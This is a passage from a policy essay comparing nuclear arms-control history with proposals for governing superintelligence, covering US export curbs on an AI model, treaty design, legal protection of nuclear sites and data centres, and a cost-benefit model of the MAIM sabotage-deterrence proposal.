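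A licence requirement on these grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is "without precedent", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export. On 26 June it exempted some "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

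Anthropic could go on building more powerful models under the order, so it was not an attempt to restrain AI development. It is still evidence of how restraint might look to other countries. The government treated the same model as too dangerous for an Indian bank but acceptable for an American one. If it later asked India to support limits on superintelligence, Indian officials would have reason to ask whether those limits would also depend on nationality.

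The reaction in India resembled Singh's. Anthropic had included the country in a cyber-defence programme only weeks earlier. In *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, Das and Aryan (2026) quote the head of an Indian security company who called the order "weaponisation of technology". Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government began work on AI infrastructure under domestic control. However, Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* notes that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, has argued for building applications instead of competing to build the largest models.

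India is unlikely to make a bid for superintelligence soon. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, the leading companies may have hundreds of thousands of advanced processors or more, and India would have to spend tens of billions of dollars to close the gap. Controls like the Anthropic curbs could weaken political support for a ban by persuading governments that their safety depends on having powerful AI of their own.

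### A ban for everyone or a licence for two

A universal ban on superintelligence would restrict acquisition, as the NPT does, but a country like Kenya would give up about as little as it does under a rule against using nuclear weapons, because it has no bid for superintelligence to abandon. The ban would also protect Kenya, since an uncontrollable system built in California or Beijing would endanger people everywhere. If the nuclear pattern holds, states like Kenya could become the ban's strongest supporters.

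Whether a ban on superintelligence would entrench inequality between countries depends on what else it covers. The draft superintelligence agreement would also restrict improvements in general AI and the use of even small groups of advanced chips. A country with few chips and no leading models would be agreeing to stay behind. Equal rules can preserve an unequal starting point, which was roughly the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan. Drafters could reduce the problem by setting limits that a national university or health service would never reach, but such generous limits would become more dangerous each year as algorithms improved.

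The alternative is for the United States, alone or with China, to develop superintelligence and keep everyone else from trying. Its supporters can argue that fewer developers are easier to supervise, and that the leading powers will agree only to a rule that favours them. The NPT is some evidence for the second claim, since the privileges it gave the superpowers helped make it acceptable to them.

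The five nuclear states already had the bomb when they signed the NPT, and the treaty recognized a fact that nobody could easily change. Nobody has superintelligence, so a licence to build it would create a privilege, perhaps a permanent one, because the winner might be able to stop anyone from catching up. Other countries would share the risk of losing control of it without having any say in the attempt. A licence would also damage the stigma against building it, because it is hard to persuade people that an act is abhorrent while two governments are doing it with official permission. Outsiders would probably see the rule as a way to protect those governments' lead.

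### Whether benefits buy consent

Some proposals would compensate the countries that abstain. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 plan, "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny essential inputs to states that refused to join. O'Keefe modelled it on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to spread civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality. Others have made the same criticism of the nuclear regime.

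The NPT's promise of peaceful technology has a mixed record. The IAEA helps about 150 countries and territories with work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, and the release of sterilized insects eradicated the tsetse fly from Zanzibar in the 1990s. These programmes are cheap, popular and very hard to turn into weapons. Reactors are easier to misuse. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales, and developing countries complained that the exporters were taking back what the treaty had promised. In 2008 the group exempted India, giving it much of what the treaty had promised its members even though India had never joined.

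Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance encourages proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that had more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

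There is also little sign that access to nuclear technology was enough to win consent. It probably helped with Sweden, which received cheap American reactor fuel. But when the nuclear powers wanted members to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995, states without nuclear weapons bargained over the nuclear hierarchy itself. The nuclear powers had to promise a test ban and further steps towards disarmament, and Arab states obtained a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

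For AI, the most valuable benefits to share are also the riskiest. Governments in the Global South are asking for computing power, which is the main thing inspectors would need to control. A company could instead offer access to its models over the internet, but the June order showed that Washington can cut off such access in an evening. Publishing a model for anyone to download would provide more reliable access because nobody could withdraw it, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

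Specialized AI is the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's cancer clinics. Rich countries could pay for systems that diagnose tuberculosis or forecast monsoons, and guarantee access to them by treaty, without bringing anyone much closer to superintelligence. This would be worth doing anyway, but the record of 1995 suggests that recipients would still want to know whether the donors had stopped building superintelligence themselves.

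## Rules against attacking nuclear and AI facilities

A government that doubts a rival's promise to stop building superintelligence could attack the data centres where it suspects the work is continuing. During the Second World War, the Allies bombed a Norwegian heavy-water plant to slow Germany's nuclear programme. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes later plans that leaders dropped, including American strikes on Soviet, Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes and a Soviet strike on China's. The leaders expected such strikes to achieve little and feared a wider war. In the Middle East, however, governments have attacked nuclear sites repeatedly.

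People object to attacks on nuclear facilities for two reasons. Bombing a working reactor could spread radiation over a large area, and bombing anything in another country violates its sovereignty. Only the radiation danger is a reason to treat nuclear sites differently from other targets, since sovereignty protects an ordinary factory as much as an enrichment plant.

### The existing rules

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release water or radiation and so cause severe losses among civilians. The same test applies to military targets at or near these sites. A power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the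 only feasible way to end that support.

The article does not cover research reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories or stores of spent fuel, which have only the general protection the law gives civilian objects. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not ratified the protocol. Customary law, which binds even states outside a treaty, still requires them to take particular care around such installations.

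India and Pakistan agreed to a much broader ban in 1988. The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. The ban covers reactors of all kinds, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and large stores of radioactive material. On 1 January each year, and whenever anything changes, each government must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, point out that the ban is unconditional, whereas Article 56 has exceptions for military use.

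The IAEA's General Conference, in which all the agency's members vote, has asked for a worldwide ban on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities since the 1980s. Its 1985 resolution, *Protection of nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes against armed attacks*, recalls its earlier call for binding rules. *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009) repeats the conference's view that attacking these facilities, or even threatening to, violates the principles of the UN Charter. But the General Conference's resolutions aren't binding, and an attacker can claim that the facility was not peaceful. Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva drafted provisions for a treaty but never agreed on one.

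### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor near Baghdad. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council unanimously and strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council affirmed Iraq's sovereign right to a peaceful nuclear programme and called the attack a serious threat to the IAEA's inspections, which Iraq had accepted. It also said Iraq was entitled to compensation and asked Israel to open its own facilities to inspectors. The resolution's objections rest on sovereignty and the bargain behind the NPT, and it does not mention radiation.

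Israel's government, however, said it had to strike before the reactor started working because bombing it later would have spread fallout over Baghdad. A rule that protects only dangerous facilities therefore gives an attacker a reason to strike before a facility becomes dangerous.

Israel paid no compensation and did not accept the inspections. The United States held back some fighter jets for about two months, and the IAEA suspended its technical assistance. Mehmood thinks the main harm was strategic, since the attack may have accelerated Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons and it made Arab governments feel less secure.

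In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. The Security Council did not condemn this attack, and few governments did. Israel said nothing officially until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so other governments could avoid taking a position. Syria had also hidden the site from inspectors, whereas Iraq had let them into Osirak. Israel violated another state's sovereignty both times, so sovereignty alone can't explain why the reactions were so different.

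The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally acknowledged it. Iran complained but had no bomb damage to show other countries. Stuxnet is probably the best nuclear precedent for sabotage of an AI project. Such sabotage might also look like a technical fault for months.

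### Zaporizhzhia and Iran

Russian forces attacked and captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in early March 2022. According to Akhtar and Neog, this was the first military operation to directly target a working nuclear power plant. Russia and Ukraine have both ratified Protocol I, so Article 56 applied in full. Mehmood argues that Russia raised the risk of a radiation leak to frighten Ukraine's neighbours into seeking an end to the war. Russia's motives are hard to establish, but if he is right, the danger that is supposed to protect a reactor also made it useful for blackmail.

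Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The BRICS governments condemned the strikes without naming either attacker, while the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. ANI's *Iran to push resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites at IAEA* (2025) reports that Iran planned to ask the IAEA's General Conference for a ban that September. Iran withdrew the proposal before a vote, after American lobbying.

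The attacks resumed when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days the IAEA confirmed damage to the entrances at Natanz but expected no radiological consequences (Washington Examiner's *UN nuclear watchdog says Iran nuclear site damaged in strikes* (2026)). Natanz came under attack again on 21 March. Russia's foreign ministry protested that the site was under IAEA safeguards and asked the UN and the IAEA for an objective assessment (Nuclear Engineering International's *Natanz strikes continue*). A week later Israel said it had hit a heavy-water reactor and a uranium processing plant (AFP's *Iran reports strike at Bushehr nuclear plant, third in 10 days* (2026)).

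Several strikes landed close to Iran's only working nuclear power plant, at Bushehr. In March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, responded that any attack at or near a nuclear power plant "should never take place", according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. In April a fragment killed a worker at the plant (American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*). Reuters' *IAEA confirms impact recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026) describes another strike 75 metres from the site's perimeter. In July, during renewed fighting, Grossi said the agency had still not confirmed a direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026).

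| Attack | Danger of radiation | Main response | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Low, since the reactor was unfinished | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council | Delayed jets and lost IAEA assistance |
| Syria, 2007 | Low, since the reactor was not running | Very little | Almost none |
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | Low | Iranian protests | The code escaped, and Iran built up its own hacking forces |
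| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | High | A 2024 General Assembly demand that Russia withdraw (99 votes to 9, with 60 abstentions) | Hard to separate from sanctions over the invasion |
| Iran, 2025 | Mostly low | Condemnation by Russia, China and many developing countries | Iranian missile attacks and less access for inspectors |
| Iran, 2026 | Low at most sites, high at Bushehr | Protests by Russia and the IAEA | Iranian attacks across the region |

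No attacker in the table was severely punished for choosing a nuclear target. Whether states condemned an attack depended more on their alliances than on how dangerous it was. The Security Council condemned a strike on a nuclear facility in 1981 but has not condemned one in the same terms since. At the NPT conference in May 2026, negotiators dropped a condemnation of the attacks on Iran from their draft.

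The attackers followed the radiation rule somewhat better than the sovereignty rule. Israel openly claimed strikes on enrichment and heavy-water sites, but nobody claimed to have attacked the Bushehr reactor. However, the attackers had good reasons to spare Bushehr even without Article 56, because Russia helped to build and run the plant and destroying it would have done little to stop Iran from making a bomb.

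### The lists that survived a crisis

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, with missiles, drones and attacks on air bases. Rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear weapons site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, but the Indian air force denied it and the IAEA reported no radiation leak. The two countries' pact not to attack each other's nuclear installations held, according to The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations*. On 1 January 2026, diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi exchanged lists of those installations (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026)). It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

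Critics such as Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy analyst, regard the pact as largely symbolic, arguing that satellites can find the sites anyway and that the threat of retaliation protects them. That threat did matter at the start. After the attack on Osirak, Pakistan feared that India would attack its enrichment plant, and in 1983 its chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Each country could hurt the other badly, so it is hard to tell how much restraint the pact has added.

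Mehmood argues that the pact between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites has added some restraint. Military commanders need political permission before they attack a listed site, which slows them down, and he thinks both countries have been able to relax the air defences around their installations. The pact also gave each country a commitment to appeal to. In May 1998 Pakistan accused India of planning to bomb its nuclear sites, and India replied that it would honour the agreement. Military plans are secret, though, and Mehmood partly infers these effects from how armed forces normally work.

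The lists reveal surprisingly little about exactly where the sites are. Mehmood studied the only published pair, from 1999, and found that the coordinates omit seconds. He calculates that a site could be anywhere within 3 to 6 kilometres of the stated point. At 6 kilometres, an attacker would have to search about 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive installations, the lists give only a nearby town.

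The governments also seem to leave some sites out. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each has questioned whether the other's list is complete. Mehmood thinks omissions are legal because the agreement doesn't say the lists must include every site. That is a generous reading of a promise to disclose "its nuclear installations and facilities", but allowing omissions may have helped the pact last.

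### The legal status of a data centre

A bombed data centre releases no radiation, so neither Article 56 nor any rule written for nuclear sites would cover it. The harm would come from losing the services it provided to other people. For example, when a fire damaged a French data centre in 2021, more than 3.6 million web pages went offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

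In wartime, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and armies may attack only military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how the test applies to a data centre. It becomes a military objective if two conditions hold:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

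A data centre that runs an army's targeting software easily meets the first condition, while one that stores park rangers' personnel files does not. A contract between a data centre's owner and the army isn't enough, because the building itself has to be useful to the army. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

Even when a data centre is a military objective, an attack on it must be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the building hosts both an army's targeting software and a hospital's patient records, the United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective and would not count damage to the hospital's servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. Under both approaches, foreseeable deaths from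 the loss of the hospital's records count, but inconvenience, such as a day without access to a bank account, does not.

These rules protect a bid for superintelligence only in some cases. If a company is training a general model that no army uses yet, a wartime enemy would need good evidence that an army was going to use it before it could lawfully attack. A hypothetical benefit is not enough. But if the armed forces already run their AI in the same building, the enemy may be able to attack the building lawfully, whatever else is there. Governments can reduce this danger by separating military from civilian computing, though the law requires this only where it is feasible. The self-contained data centres that Amazon makes for the US Department of Defense could help.

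In peacetime, the main protection for nuclear and AI facilities is the UN Charter's ban on force. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and a government could make the same claim about a rival's training run. The Security Council rejected Israel's argument, and its reasoning didn't depend on radiation, so it would apply equally to a data centre.

### Drones over the Gulf

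Iran attacked commercial data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the attacks disrupted banking and payments. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that they disabled two of the three zones that make up Amazon's UAE operations. Customers often spread their data across zones for protection, but that helps much less when two fail at once.

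Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence work. There is no public evidence of such support. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon but generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. Iranian state television added that the purpose was to "identify the role" of the centres. That is a poor legal defence because an attacker must identify a military objective before firing at it.

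Experts condemned the strikes more confidently than the available facts allowed. Vincent Boulanin, an arms control researcher, thought the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful, according to Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026). However, Just Security's lawyers concluded that nobody could judge definitively without knowing what was on the servers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran Kills, Wounds Civilians Across Gulf; Deliberately Targets Economic Centers* (2026) condemned Iran's attacks on civilian objects in general, such as airports, hotels and financial centres.

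The governments at war did not treat data centres as off limits. The digital-rights organization SMEX describes reported American and Israeli strikes on at least two in Tehran, one linked to the Revolutionary Guards, and further Iranian attacks on Amazon's sites in Bahrain. On 31 March Iran's state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia (NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*). Iran gave a military justification, which suggests that it accepted the general rule against attacking civilian objects, but it did not concede that data centres deserve special protection.

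These were ordinary cloud facilities, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. The attacks still make it harder to establish a norm against striking AI facilities, because campaigners can no longer point to an unbroken record of restraint. Such a record was one source of the nuclear taboo.

### The UN's cyber norm

A rival could also sabotage a data centre with a cyberattack. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for cyber operations in peacetime. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure, or impair its services to the public, through cyber operations that violate international law. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus that December. In the same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which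 blamed Russia.

Each state decides which infrastructure it considers critical, and Britain added data centres in 2024. But the norm mainly protects services to the public, so it fits a cloud that hospitals use much better than a cluster of chips that only trains a new model. If a saboteur secretly corrupted that model's training data, the public would lose no service it already had. A new AI facility is a little like Osirak in that the case for protecting it gets stronger once it is working and people depend on it.

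### An AI version of the India–Pakistan agreement

The United States and China could try to fill these gaps with a short agreement modelled on the one from 1988:

| | India and Pakistan | Hypothetical AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Any action aimed at damaging a nuclear installation | Any action aimed at damaging an AI facility, including its data and models |
| Facilities covered | Reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, radioactive stores | Data centres with at least 10,000 advanced AI chips, and the plants that make those chips |
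| What each side lists | Latitude and longitude | Latitude and longitude, without seconds |
| When | 1 January and after any change | The same |
| Exception for military use | None | None at first |

The definition needs a threshold, since an agreement that covered every AI chip would include universities and offices. A list of sites with at least 10,000 chips would probably reveal few that intelligence agencies could not find anyway. Vague coordinates would hide little, because such a site needs a large power supply and conspicuous cooling equipment. But a threshold of 100 chips would expose small sites that a rival might never have found.

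An attacker could learn some useful things even from a list of large sites. A data centre full of AI chips can look much like one used for ordinary data storage, so listing a site would confirm that it was worth attacking. Yearly changes to the list would show how fast a country was adding large sites. The list would probably reveal more about China, since American companies often announce their sites to attract investors and customers. To limit what an attacker could learn, the two governments could leave out who owned each site, how many chips it had and what the chips were used for. An attacker would still have to work out where a company was training its most advanced model and where it kept copies of it.

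A secret bid for superintelligence would probably not be on the list. The 1988 agreement appears to protect unlisted sites too, since its ban covers "any" installation. An AI agreement that did the same would protect the projects that rivals feared most. Protecting only listed sites would give governments a reason to disclose them, but a rival might then think it was allowed to attack any site that wasn't listed.

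Violations would also be harder to detect. Everyone would notice an air raid on a reactor, but a company whose training run was sabotaged might blame its own engineers. The agreement would need to distinguish sabotage from spying, because neither government is likely to give up spying. Stealing a copy of a model leaves the original intact, so the ban on damage would not cover it.

An agreement modelled on the 1988 one would also leave out sites in third countries. The 1988 agreement covers installations "in the other country", but the data centres that Iran hit were American-owned and in the Gulf, and the most important chip plants are in Taiwan. The United States would want to include both. China, which regards Taiwan as its own territory, would be very unlikely to accept an American list of facilities there.

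The unconditional ban would probably be the first thing to fail in a war. India and Pakistan can spare each other's enrichment plants during a short conflict because the bomb fuel they make has little immediate effect on the fighting. A data centre used to choose missile targets could affect the fighting within minutes. The two governments might accept an exception for military computing, but only if each moved that computing out of the buildings it wanted to protect and could believe that the other had done the same.

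Both sides would also have to want the protection. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 extending the agreement to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused, partly because its army was weaker and it relied on being able to threaten those targets. A country that was losing the race to superintelligence might refuse to protect its rival's data centres for the same reason.

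## Stigmatizing strikes while threatening sabotage

A government that refuses to protect its rival's data centres may want to keep the option of sabotaging them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal to deter bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them, depends on that option. A taboo on striking AI facilities would weaken the threat, because the rival would doubt that any government would accept the disgrace of carrying it out.

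### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue as follows:

1. If one state alone had a superintelligence and could control it, that state could dominate all the others. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger.
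2. Other states will therefore see a bid as a threat to their survival, whatever the state making it promises.
3. They can find the project and disrupt it, because it needs huge data centres and fragile supply chains, and most AI companies have poor security.
4. A state that expects sabotage will probably not make a bid.

The three men listed the possible responses in order of escalation, starting with spying. If spying reveals a dangerous project, insiders or hackers can covertly sabotage the training so that the finished model performs worse than its makers expected. The next step is an open cyberattack, for example on a data centre's cooling system. The last two steps are physical attacks on data centres, which the men thought would probably be unnecessary, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

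They also suggested ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments would explain the ladder to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check whether a data centre was being used for a bid or only to run chatbots for the public. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects too heavily, because a project that nobody could sabotage would leave frightened rivals to choose between submission and a larger war.

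A government has to make such a threat publicly. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written by the same three men, argues that MAIM will work only if the United States makes clear its position on rivals' destabilizing projects. But a government can't easily announce that it is ready to wreck data centres while teaching its public that doing so is unthinkable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials grasp the danger, and expect sabotage in self-defence to become more acceptable. MAIM would therefore benefit if bids for superintelligence were stigmatized, but its supporters have to keep the strikes used to stop them from being stigmatized too.

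### What the critics say

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, responded to MAIM within days. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state pursuing total dominance is the one coercing everyone else. Their reply works if a bid is under way, but if the target turned out to be a company training a better chatbot, most of the world would side with Rehman and colleagues.

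Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, and fears that both governments would watch each other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say such dangers come from the race itself. They are partly right, since rivals would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks even without a declared policy of sabotage, but such a policy would also give officials a plan and a reason to act early.

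*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions whether sabotage would work. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In wargames about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed AI development. MIRI would prefer to deter rivals much earlier, when they make advanced chips or gather them in large numbers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a bid, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

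Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about red lines. They would draw one at fully autonomous AI research, but they think a vague line can deter too. American generals have said that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. A vague line may well make a rival cautious, but it is less helpful to onlookers, who have to judge after a strike whether the victim had crossed it. They would probably side with their allies.

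### The strike inequality

A simple inequality shows how stigma weakens the threat. Suppose that a state strikes if

qL > C + S,

where q is the chance that the rival's project succeeds, L is the loss to the state if it does, C is the direct cost of striking (including any retaliation) and S is the stigma. Let q = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 15, so a strike avoids an expected loss of 30. At S = 10 the total cost is 25 and the rival has reason to believe the threat. At S = 20 the cost is 35 and the threat is empty.

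The obvious solution is to make the stigma depend on the target. Observers could forgive a strike on a confirmed bid and condemn any other strike.

| Target | Stigma (S) | Expected loss avoided | Total cost (C + S) | Does the state strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI facility, under a weak taboo | 10 | 30 | 25 | Yes |
| Any AI facility, under a strong taboo | 20 | 30 | 35 | No |
| A confirmed bid | 5 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
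| An ordinary data centre | 40 | 0 | 55 | No |

The last two rows would satisfy both camps if governments always knew which kind of target they were looking at. Suppose instead that a government thinks there is a chance r that the target is a real bid. It now strikes only if

30r > 15 + 5r + 40(1 − r),

which means that r has to be above about 0.85.

That standard is hard to meet. Suppose a rival has twenty large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. Intelligence analysts recognize a real bid 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary project 10 percent of the time. On average they will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 ordinary projects, so a flagged project has only a 32 percent chance of being a bid. A careful government would never strike, and its rival would know that. To make the threat believable again, the analysts would have to cut their false alarm rate from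 10 percent to less than 1 percent.

Real analysts are unlikely to be that good. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might mistake for a sprint to superintelligence. They might also miss a real bid that relied on a better algorithm instead of more chips. A frightened government could overestimate r and attack an ordinary data centre, particularly if it thought its rival was about to attack first.

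Even a government that was certain it had found a real bid would have to convince everyone else, perhaps with evidence it wanted to keep secret. If it had only an even chance of being believed, its expected stigma for striking a real bid would be 22.5, and the threat would again be empty. Campaigners could reduce the stigma on mistaken strikes to make governments less hesitant, but ordinary data centres would then lose some of their protection.

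These results depend on the chosen values. If sabotage only halved the rival's chance of success, it would avoid an expected loss of just 15 and wouldn't be worthwhile even without stigma. A government that expected to be destroyed might set L at 1,000, and S would have to reach 285 to restrain it. So a taboo changes the decision only when sabotage is fairly effective and the feared loss is serious but bearable. People who think superintelligence threatens a state's survival should worry less that stigma will make MAIM's threat empty, and more that a taboo won't protect anyone.

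### Threats inside the nuclear taboo

Governments already uphold a taboo while threatening to do something very similar to what it forbids. The nuclear taboo covers first use, so a state can threaten nuclear retaliation without contradicting it. The threat may support the taboo by making first use more dangerous.

MAIM doesn't work this way. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack triggers retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM involves preemption, not retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Seth Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, propose a closer AI equivalent of nuclear retaliation. They suggest that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Those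 threats would reinforce a taboo on strikes.

Supporters of MAIM could answer that the bid is the first act of aggression and sabotage is a response to it. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this argument when they say that states could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war. But other governments would have to agree, so bids would have to be stigmatized before sabotage could be accepted as a response.

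NATO's Cold War policy is a more encouraging precedent for MAIM. The alliance's threat to use nuclear weapons first conflicted with the taboo, but it may still have made Soviet leaders cautious, because they couldn't be sure it was empty. A rival might likewise hesitate to make a bid for superintelligence even if it thought stigma would probably prevent a strike.

### Promises and threats

Mazarr makes the best case for something close to a full taboo. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so neither government would face a single moment when it must strike or submit. If he is right, the greater danger is a war that begins by mistake. He also argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could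 gain by striking first, and that MAIM gets this lesson backwards.

An advocate of a full taboo can also argue, following Schelling, that people can converge on "no attacks on AI facilities" without negotiating, but not on "no attacks unless the evidence of a bid is good enough".

Besides promises, Mazarr would have the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. But hidden and scattered chips are much harder to inspect, so following this advice would make a treaty against superintelligence more difficult to verify.

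The strongest argument for deterrence is that a government might keep a promise not to strike only until it was really frightened. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his conclusion, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for such a threshold, the point when AI takes over AI research. If governments will consider sabotage anyway, it is safer to discuss its limits beforehand and start with the mildest measures. The threat of sabotage also gives a reluctant state a reason to accept inspectors. A full taboo would protect hospital records, but it would also protect the most reckless AI project.

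The promise is the better policy if progress is gradual. MAIM's deterrence is better if progress comes in a sudden jump, but only if sabotage can stop the project and governments can recognize it in time. MAIM therefore depends on more conditions, though the promise would fail more badly in a sudden jump.

### Four compromises

One compromise is to condemn physical attacks but tolerate cyberattacks. This would leave the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, which MAIM's proposers think would probably be enough. People would need little persuasion, because they already tolerate hacking more readily than bombing. But a cyberattack on a power plant could also cut power to a hospital, so people would still have to judge the damage as well as the method. And if hacking merely delayed a bid, a frightened government would have to accept defeat or break the taboo. The compromise would probably save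 some lives, but it wouldn't protect data centres from much of the sabotage they are likely to face.

The second is to protect only facilities that accept inspection. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that no training run used more than 10^24 operations, and that runs above 10^22 had approval. These checks would reduce the mistakes that undermine a stigma that depends on what the target is. Expelling the inspectors would also be a public act on a known date, which makes it a much clearer line than any level of AI capability.

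Inspected sites can still be attacked, as those at Osirak and in Iran were. MIRI also identifies a circular argument in MAIM, whose proposers want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, although a state can't tell which projects to threaten without inspections. Two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on inspections before either suspected the other of a bid, but they would then be less afraid and have less reason to agree.

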